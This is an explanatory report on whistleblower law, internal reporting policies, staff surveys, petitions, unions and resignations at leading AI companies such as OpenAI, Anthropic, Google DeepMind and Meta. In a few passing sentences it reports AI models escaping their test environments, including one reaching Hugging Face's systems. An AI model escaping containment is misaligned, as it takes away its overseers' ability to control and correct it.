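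British law comes closest to protecting warnings about dangers that break no law. A worker makes a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include a likely danger to somebody's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. She can tell her employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. Going to the press is much harder to justify. She normally has to show that publishing was reasonable, and that she had already reported the matter or had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

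A contract term is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The lifetime ban on criticism in some Google DeepMind contracts therefore can't lawfully prevent a researcher from warning a listed regulator about a dangerous model, though it could still apply to an essay arguing that Google should not work with armed forces. The official list of regulators consists of bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner's Office, and a danger from an AI model may not clearly fall within the remit of any of them. Compensation for a whistleblower's dismissal has no upper limit.

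### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has been with the committee on health, education, labour and pensions since May 2025. The Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons lead its bipartisan sponsors. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the bill would protect current and former staff who report that a company has broken the law or failed to deal with a serious AI threat to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security weaknesses that could let somebody steal AI technology, so it might have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner for his memo to OpenAI's board.

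An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for such laws, lists reinstatement, double back pay and damages among the remedies. Employers couldn't make staff sign away these rights or take their claims to private arbitration.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The amendment would also protect contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower terms.

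None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Federal law could even reduce protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government stop the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the final law overrode SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it, safety staff in California would have less protection than they do now. A coalition that included the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders, asking them to let states keep stronger rules. The coalition mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserve attention.

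### Dangerous but lawful conduct

The largest gap in American law concerns conduct that is dangerous but breaks no rule. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body, because most statutes for private-sector workers protect only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. They single out New York as an exception among the states. Its law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an engineer in a company's Manhattan office may have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco with the same worry.

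Companies can fairly object that "danger" is a matter of opinion in AI. Serious researchers disagree about whether some models are safe to build at all, and a law that protected every such opinion could turn each lost argument into a legal claim. Sayidali and colleagues answer that the "substantial and specific" standard has applied to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The standard would at least exclude a general fear about where AI is heading, because an engineer would need to identify a particular model and something particular that it might do.

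Making sure that a report leads to action is harder. Officials can open a case when they hear about a violation, but they may have no power to act on a danger that is legal. The whistleblower bills would therefore do the most good alongside rules about the dangers themselves.

A second gap is that whistleblower laws don't cover warnings to outside evaluators such as METR, who may understand a technical danger better than any official. Extending the laws to these warnings would make it easier for company secrets to spread, and a company can't easily check who at an evaluator has seen those secrets. A possible compromise is to protect warnings to government-approved evaluators.

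The table lists the main protections as they stood in early December 2026.

| Type of concern | Jurisdiction | Protected recipient | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay or working conditions, raised with colleagues | United States, except supervisors and independent contractors | Colleagues, managers, the NLRB and often the public | Reinstatement and back pay through the NLRB |
| Suspected breach of the law | California | Government, or a manager or colleague able to investigate | Lawsuit for lost pay and other damages |
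| Catastrophic AI danger, lawful or not | California, for safety staff at frontier developers | Attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague able to investigate | Lawsuit, early court order and legal fees |
| Substantial and specific danger to the public | New York | A manager or a public body | Lawsuit, with reinstatement and lost pay |
| Fraud on investors | United States | The SEC; at listed companies also managers and Congress | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled for some who went to the SEC |
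| Breach of the AI Act | European Union | Internal channel or public authority; the public in limited cases | National courts, where the employer must justify the penalty |
| Danger to anyone's health or safety | United Kingdom | Employer, lawyer or listed regulator; the press in limited cases | Compensation without an upper limit |
| Substantial AI danger, lawful or not | United States, proposed only | Government, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement and double back pay, if Congress passes the bill |
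| Moral objection to a lawful contract | United States | None under whistleblower law | None, unless staff can link it to their working conditions |

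## Reporting lines and staff surveys, and how well they work

A reporting line is an official way to raise a concern inside a company, such as a hotline, a named officer or a board committee. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give safety staff an anonymous line, but the companies design it themselves, and most keep the details private.

OpenAI is the main exception. It was the first leading AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people who work at such companies. The 2024 policy was three pages long. The current one, which OpenAI (2026) issued on January 12, has 13 pages and is detailed enough for a reader to trace a concern from the first report to the board.

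### A report's route through OpenAI

Suppose a tester at OpenAI thinks colleagues released a model without a test required by the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety rules. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. If she feels uncomfortable doing that, or nobody responds, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline the team manages for spoken and written reports.

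Her report can fail at this first step if the hotline doesn't work. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and found obstacles to reporting at about a fifth of them. Staff may also not know about a working hotline, or not trust it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies.

The tester can stay anonymous. OpenAI says it has no access to the data that would identify her, and investigators can send her questions through the hotline. But the details in her report may reveal who she is. If only six people knew about the missing test, and she had already complained about it in a meeting, as OpenAI encourages, her colleagues will guess that she wrote the report. Anonymity can also hurt her if she later sues for retaliation, because she may be unable to prove that her managers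 knew she made the report.

Compliance then decides what kind of report it is. OpenAI investigates misconduct, but it gives an "AI safety concern" a review that it says is not a formal investigation. The policy lists a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, and an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. The missing test could therefore count as either, depending on whether somebody skipped it deliberately. The tester probably doesn't know whether it was deliberate, and an investigation might be the only way to find out.

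In a misconduct case, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. In a safety review, Compliance consults "relevant subject matter experts", and AIWI points out that it's unclear whether any come from outside the company. The people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it, so an expert may be judging a close colleague's decision.

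The safety review is meant to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If an executive knew about the missing test and released the model anyway, Compliance can conclude that this was a business decision and close the matter. This is partly reasonable, because compliance staff aren't qualified to overrule researchers on whether a model is dangerous. But the tester may have believed from the start that the executive had enough information and still made the wrong decision.

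OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the case involved retaliation or harassment, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing it. These deadlines apply only to misconduct reports. OpenAI tells someone who raises a safety concern when the review is over, but doesn't say how long that might take. AIWI also found no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. Without an update, the person who raised the concern can't tell whether the review is slow or nobody has read the report.

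Compliance may pass the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises them on risk, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The tester has no right to insist on this, and AIWI found no way to appeal. Even the advisory group can't stop a release, because OpenAI's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, recommends removing the leaders' power to do so. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October wrote to the advisory group and the board committee, but only after they lost their jobs.

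The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a procedure better suited to disagreements between experts. An employee who thinks a technical decision is wrong can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel, which normally includes someone from a list she proposed, examines it, and a senior manager answers in writing. She can appeal and can ask the NRC to publish the record. The process would be too slow for a model due out next week, but the panel has to consider whether the decision was right, not only whether the proper people made it.

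### Arrangements at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic has since published one that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that other policies, which aren't public, cover illegal conduct and everything else. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside supplier, and can log back in to exchange messages. Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 Anthropic promised a route to the board for reports about that officer's conduct.

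In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This helps employees who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague. But the process covers only what the Responsible Scaling Policy promises, so employees can't use it to report breaches of commitments that Anthropic has withdrawn. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for retreating in 2026 from one such commitment, which was to pause development on its own if the risks became too great.

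Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation, and the company gave the institute more details in a survey. Meta also keeps its full policy private and summarises it in a code of conduct. In its survey response, Meta said it was developing a procedure for reports about catastrophic AI risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. These reports would all go to the chief AI officer, who perhaps has the most to lose if a concern delays a model.

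xAI told the institute in 2025 that it had a policy but didn't publish it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records. It did not answer the 2026 survey. The company has said that its employees may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Who receives safety reports | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
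| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance, which may involve senior leaders or a board committee | No formal investigation of safety concerns, and no appeal |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety rules only | Responsible Scaling Officer by default | Covers only what those rules promise |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Several routes, with few public details | Outsiders can't check the policy |
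| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Governance staff, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, under a planned procedure | The head of AI receives reports about the AI division |
| xAI | No policy | Not public | Almost nothing is public |

### The "Right to Warn" letter and what came of it

Several of these arrangements respond to demands that AI employees made in 2024. On June 4 that year, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The group argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

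Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded to the insiders' letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found that the complaints lacked detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter, made only one specific allegation to The New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

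One of the letter's four demands was that companies stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, or threatening people's vested shares over such criticism. Companies have done more to meet this demand than the other three. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only by mutual agreement, and Anthropic and Google have also cut back theirs.

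The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by Saunders, one of the signatories, describes a good version in which a report goes to all the directors and suitable government officials at the same time. Its example of a bad version is a phone line to a single director who could identify the caller and keep the matter quiet. OpenAI's Integrity Line is better than the bad version because it offers anonymity and more than one person handles a report. But the report goes to Compliance, which decides who else sees it, and no leading company is known to send each safety report automatically to an outside body.

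Progress on the demand for a "culture of open criticism" is harder to judge. The staff petition at OpenAI and the debates in Dario Amodei's Slack channel at Anthropic suggest that both companies tolerate some criticism. But the letter's demand was for freedom to criticise in public, using internal information that isn't a trade secret. OpenAI told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures.

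Finally, the signatories asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. No leading American company appears to have promised this to all its staff. In the same survey, OpenAI said it fully protected disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, when internal routes fail, but in its note to that answer it mentioned only government agencies. Its policy protects reports to outside authorities, and refers to the media only in an appendix on the limited circumstances in which EU law may protect public disclosure. Staff in the United States would therefore be taking a risk if they relied on the survey answer when going to a journalist.

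### Outside assessments

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* asks them to set out who is protected, what they can report, how investigations work and which outside authorities they can approach. A related appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cites figures from the SEC, the US securities regulator, showing that three-quarters of the people who won awards for their information had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisations. Because all of them eventually went to the SEC, the figure can't show how often internal routes work.

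AIWI and a group of legal scholars also reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy, and AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of the recommendations. One complaint about the old policy, also made in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, was that reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. The compliance team now coordinates reports, but AIWI still found it unclear how independent that team is from executives. AIWI also warned that an internal policy may give staff no rights they can enforce in court.

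In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew thought OpenAI's revision could pressure other companies to follow. But by June 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published full policies.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. The criteria cover how staff can report, how the company protects them, how it investigates, how it checks that the system works, and whether the policy specifically addresses AI safety. A company got zero on any criterion for which the institute had no information. Separately, a panel of outside experts graded each company's governance, including its legal structure and its record of treating whistleblowers.

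| Company | Policy score, late 2025 | Policy score, July 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | F |

Meta's score more than doubled, but Meta answered the survey in 2026 and not in 2025, so the increase may reflect greater openness more than improvement. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero on whether anonymous reporters can exchange messages with investigators, although OpenAI's policy describes a way for them to do so. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

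The survey answers are also hard to check. Google scored nine out of ten for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety reports, although some of its London staff have contracts with a lifetime ban on criticising it. Google's answer may have been accurate, since a company can exempt safety reports from such a ban, but an employee who has read only her contract wouldn't know about the exemption.

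The lowest scores, which are probably the most informative, were for checking whether the system works. Every company got zero on every criterion in this category, except Meta, which earned ten for training its staff. None of them is known to publish how many reports it receives, how many it confirms or how many reporters later complain of retaliation. Microsoft and Siemens publish such figures. The institute's evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's autumn dismissals. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that those dismissals exposed the danger of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves.

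AIWI and the institute are not fully independent, because AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies. Karl Koch also leads AIWI. One member of the institute's grading panel, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, endorsed the 2024 letter. These ties make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected critics would be, though they don't make the criticisms wrong.

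### Research on hotlines

The best evidence that hotlines help comes from other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX records to study more than a million reports from staff at roughly a thousand listed US companies. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting, a fairly large difference, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the next three years.

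This is a correlation, and managers who encourage reports may also treat people better in other ways, which would reduce lawsuits even if nobody used the hotline. The study still makes it hard to argue that a company with many reports is badly run. An AI company that received no safety reports in a year should probably worry about whether its staff trust the system.

The result applies less clearly to warnings about dangerous AI models. Hotline reports are often about harassment, theft or conflicts of interest, where an investigator can establish what happened and a victim may sue. A tester who warns that a model might deceive its users is making a prediction, so there may be no harm to find if she is wrong. Even if she is right, a lawsuit may come too late to help. Lawsuits are therefore a poor measure of whether a hotline catches the problems that worry AI researchers most.

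Some advisers tell employees to avoid internal reporting altogether. AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research that people who did so account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show a higher risk, because if 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally, they will make up 95% of retaliation cases even if reporting outside the company is just as risky. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern still makes sense, because a lawyer can explain which reports the law protects.

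### Why people stay silent

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). About 85% remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker. Many also thought speaking up would make no difference.

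An anonymous hotline can help employees who fear retaliation, but not those who expect a report to change nothing. They need to see that earlier reports led to action, and confidentiality usually prevents that.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) that employees also follow unwritten rules, often without any bad experience to justify them. They assume they shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, go over the boss's head or raise a problem without solid data. The last rule could be especially harmful at an AI company, because an early warning sign may be one strange result that nobody can reproduce. OpenAI's policy helps a little by protecting people who have a reasonable belief they can't yet prove.

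Forty interviews can't show how often employees at AI companies keep concerns to themselves. Leading researchers there have more job offers than most people in these studies, and colleagues who enjoy arguing, which may make it easier to speak up. But they may also own shares worth millions of dollars, and they may like and admire the people they would have to criticise.

### Surveys, question sessions and ombudspersons

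Companies can also ask staff what they think without waiting for a report. Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham tested this in Indian garment factories in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (2022). After a pay rise that disappointed many workers, they randomly selected some from a sample of about 2,000 and invited them to complete an anonymous survey about their jobs and supervisors. Those invited were about a fifth less likely than the others to quit over the following months. The effect was strongest among those most disappointed by the pay rise.

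Because the researchers chose workers for the survey at random, the survey almost certainly caused the difference. This supports Hirschman's idea that people who can speak up are less likely to leave. But the workers stayed without getting a better pay rise, so a survey may make people feel heard without changing what they complained about. Keeping a worried researcher is less valuable to an AI company if she stops objecting because filling in a form makes her feel that she has done her part.

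Surveys can also show whether staff are afraid to raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute suggests, as good practice, that at least 70% of staff should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". But an overall figure can hide a serious problem. In a company of 5,000 people with 300 safety staff, 89% would still agree if all 300 were afraid and 95% of everyone else were not. The company could publish results for each team, but in a team of five, a manager may guess who disagreed.

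Question sessions are quicker and more public. Votes on questions, as in Google's Dory tool, show everyone how many colleagues share a concern. But the executive still controls the answer and often the list of questions. Google, for example, removed a question about Miles Taylor. A session lasts only an hour, so an evasive answer may get no follow-up.

An ombudsperson is an independent adviser who listens in confidence and explains an employee's options, usually without starting an investigation. This suits someone who isn't yet sure whether her concern is serious. The institute says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have an "ombudsperson channel", but it uses the term for a hotline run by an outside supplier, whose software can't advise employees. Outside the companies, AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing secrets.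 It can help someone judge a technical concern, though an ombudsperson inside the company could look at the test results.

### A private hotline or an open channel

When a company closes a discussion, it often reminds staff that they can still use its official reporting routes. A hotline is clearly better for some concerns. An accusation of harassment needs privacy, and a method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model shouldn't go to 2,000 people. A hotline also protects reporters by letting them contradict an executive without giving their names.

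But people who use a hotline can't see one another's reports. If 40 employees separately report that a release is too early, Compliance knows that 40 people agree, while each of them may think she is alone. In an open channel, everyone would know how many people agreed, whether management had answered, and how convincing the answer was. An executive can easily ignore 40 private reports, or assume in good faith that somebody else is dealing with them.

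A hotline can make open discussion less likely. For example, ten employees might share a concern. One would post about it even if nobody else had, another would post if one person already had, a third if two had, and so on. If the first person posts, all ten eventually do. If she uses the hotline instead, the other nine stay quiet. Real people are less predictable, but the employees most willing to speak first are also the most likely to use an official route, and the company may praise them for doing so.

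Few people can discuss a secret project in an open staff channel without breaking a rule, and the most confident colleagues tend to set the tone. If three people react supportively to a post, they may be the only ones who agree, or another 47 may agree but be afraid to show it. Nobody has to investigate a Slack message, whereas a report to the hotline should at least leave a record that someone has to close.

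Neither a hotline nor an open channel can replace the other, but a company can give a hotline some of the advantages of an open channel. It could tell staff each quarter how many reports it received on each subject, how many it upheld and what changed as a result. It could also publish anonymous questions with their answers. Very small numbers can identify people, so a company with only two reports about one model might have to combine them with others.

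Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed another solution in *Information Escrows* (2012). A person deposits a report with a neutral organisation, which holds it until someone else reports the same thing and then passes both on. Callisto, a non-profit, has used the idea to match victims who name the same sexual offender. An AI company could let researchers choose how many people, say five, must give the same warning about a model before it goes to the board. None of them would have to be the first to speak, but this would be the wrong choice for an urgent danger that only one person had noticed.

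## Petitions, unions and public resignations

If a hotline report or an argument on Slack doesn't change a decision, staff can try to make the decision harder to sustain. A petition shows management how many people object, and some of them may later resign. Researchers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave without collecting any signatures. A recognised union can oblige the company to negotiate, though only on certain subjects. A public resignation attracts politicians and reporters, whom the company can't discipline. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who said that staff leverage had never been "very direct" and had always meant making a controversial project so much trouble that it was no longer worth continuing.

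### Project Maven and the letter of April 2026

The best-known success is the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel Google's contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In October it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles.

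The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google's commitment lasted less than seven years, until the company removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025.

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind and Google Cloud, asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. More than 18 of them held senior posts, up to vice president. The group argued that Google can't see what happens on a classified network, so harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). They also wanted Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees.

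Within days, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. According to press reports, the contract says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. A DeepMind employee called the lawful-purpose clause "vague enough to be effectively meaningless" in an interview that Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026) summarises. Google's spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI firms and remained committed to the limits on surveillance and weapons.

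About 5% of Google's staff signed the Maven letter, compared with roughly 0.3% for the 2026 letter. The 2026 letter also came very late. Quartz reports that managers had told DeepMind staff in January to expect such agreements. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier, because it had just cut ties with Anthropic for insisting on limits and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. With so many differences between the two protests, it's hard to say which mattered most.

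Google's decision to drop Maven, a military contract, after staff protests still affected the 2026 negotiations. The New York Times reported in March that the decision had made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on the company. A reputation for giving in to employees can therefore put off a customer before anyone writes a new petition, and it can give executives a reason to show that they won't give in again.

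### Meta's tracking programme

In April 2026 Meta began recording its US employees' clicks, keystrokes and browsing to train AI agents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the programme at an internal meeting by saying that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things". More than 1,600 employees signed a petition to end the programme, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, which gave many employees reason to keep quiet. The signatories made up about 2% of the remaining staff.

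By June 4 Meta had agreed to let staff pause the recording for half an hour at a time and ask for a permanent exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. On June 22 Meta suspended the whole programme. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, linked the decision to a fault that had let the entire company see sensitive data, including private conversations and performance information. Meta said it was pausing the programme while it investigated, and that it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data.

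The petition and the complaints around it probably won the half-hour pauses, a small concession for Meta. The data exposure better explains the suspension. Meta had kept recording for more than two weeks after its concessions, and a company would normally switch off a system that was exposing private conversations even without a petition. The petition may still have made the suspension easier to order, because few employees would have defended the programme. But Meta described the suspension as a pause, and if it restarted the same programme with better security, the petitioners would have won only the right to pause recording for half an hour.

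Meta's staff were also on firmer legal ground than the Google signatories, because recording someone's keystrokes is plainly a working condition.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind's London office began organising after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted on whether to ask Google for recognition, which would make the union the office's official negotiator. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% voted in favour.

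That figure covers only union members, while recognition would apply to at least 1,000 people. The union hasn't published how many members it has at DeepMind. If, hypothetically, 150 had voted, the 147 in favour would be 98% of voters but only about 15% of a 1,000-person office. Because only union members voted, Google could accurately say that there had been "no vote to unionize" among its staff.

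The CWU and a second union, Unite, jointly asked for recognition in May. The staff they represent want Google to stop supplying AI to the US defence department and the Israeli military, and to restore its old pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

On May 19 Google turned down the request for union recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called this "a standard next step" and said Google valued direct dialogue with its employees. In July, *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) reported that staff were frustrated by what they saw as senior executives' unwillingness to engage. John Chadfield of the CWU later complained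 to WIRED that management had left the matter to human resources, which treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith throughout.

On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot of the whole office, with a result binding on Google. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, the unions need only more votes in favour than against. British law used to also require support from at least 40% of everyone eligible. In an office of 1,000 eligible people, a vote of 300 to 100 in favour would have failed under that rule but would now succeed. At the start of December staff expected the ballot soon, but no date was public.

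Unions could still lose or face a long wait. In May 2025, before the law changed, the CWU applied to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge. The Central Arbitration Committee rejected its claim more than a year later (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). Unions have also gained a right to enter workplaces, and Stan reported that Google would let another union, Prospect, recruit at its offices (*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change*, 2026).

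Winning the ballot would not force Google to negotiate over military contracts. Compulsory union recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holiday, and employees told Steinhorn, whose article favours the union, that DeepMind's lawyers now rely on this limit. The lawyers are right about what Google must discuss, though it could agree to discuss more. The demand for a right to refuse certain tasks may be the most promising because it concerns an employee's own duties. British law can protect a strike over how an employer allocates work, but not a purely political strike, so whether staff may strike for a demand could depend on its wording.

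The organisers' strongest leverage may be that DeepMind can't easily replace them. Employees told Steinhorn that the company worries about losing researchers and hasn't had layoffs for years. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, thought AI companies couldn't withstand a strike because their models need continuous work, but said staff weren't close to striking. Nolan reports that the CWU has described plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

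Google's American staff formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has never formally recognised it, but Tech Newsday reports that the union has sometimes won improvements for contractors and temporary workers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had spent three years on research there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

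According to press accounts, the main evidence in Coxon's posts was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, not any secret document or hidden accident. Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him on this. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that studies how to keep AI under control, wrote that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Support from senior researchers makes the warning harder for Anthropic to dismiss than if it had come only from Coxon, who stayed four months.

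Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, responded by calling for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI. Coxon's post also led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

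Political leaders were less receptive. Solender found that the Republican leaders of Congress showed no sign of urgency, and a senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. There is no report that Congress had passed any of these bills by early December.

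The speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to a hearing on October 5, where he was due to testify alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay.

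Coxon's resignation doesn't fully explain this. Politicians were already worried because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from test environments, and Lieu's bill existed before Coxon resigned. Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, which noted that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. No public evidence shows that Coxon's departure changed what Anthropic builds or how fast.

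Biddle emphasises that Liguori resigned in October over existing military contracts, not a future catastrophe. The publicity may have helped her former colleagues, some of whom told Steinhorn that management had since become more cautious with the union's organisers.

### A proposal to Demis Hassabis

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company and left after Google signed it. His essay about the attempt doesn't quote private conversations without permission, so readers can't check much of his account.

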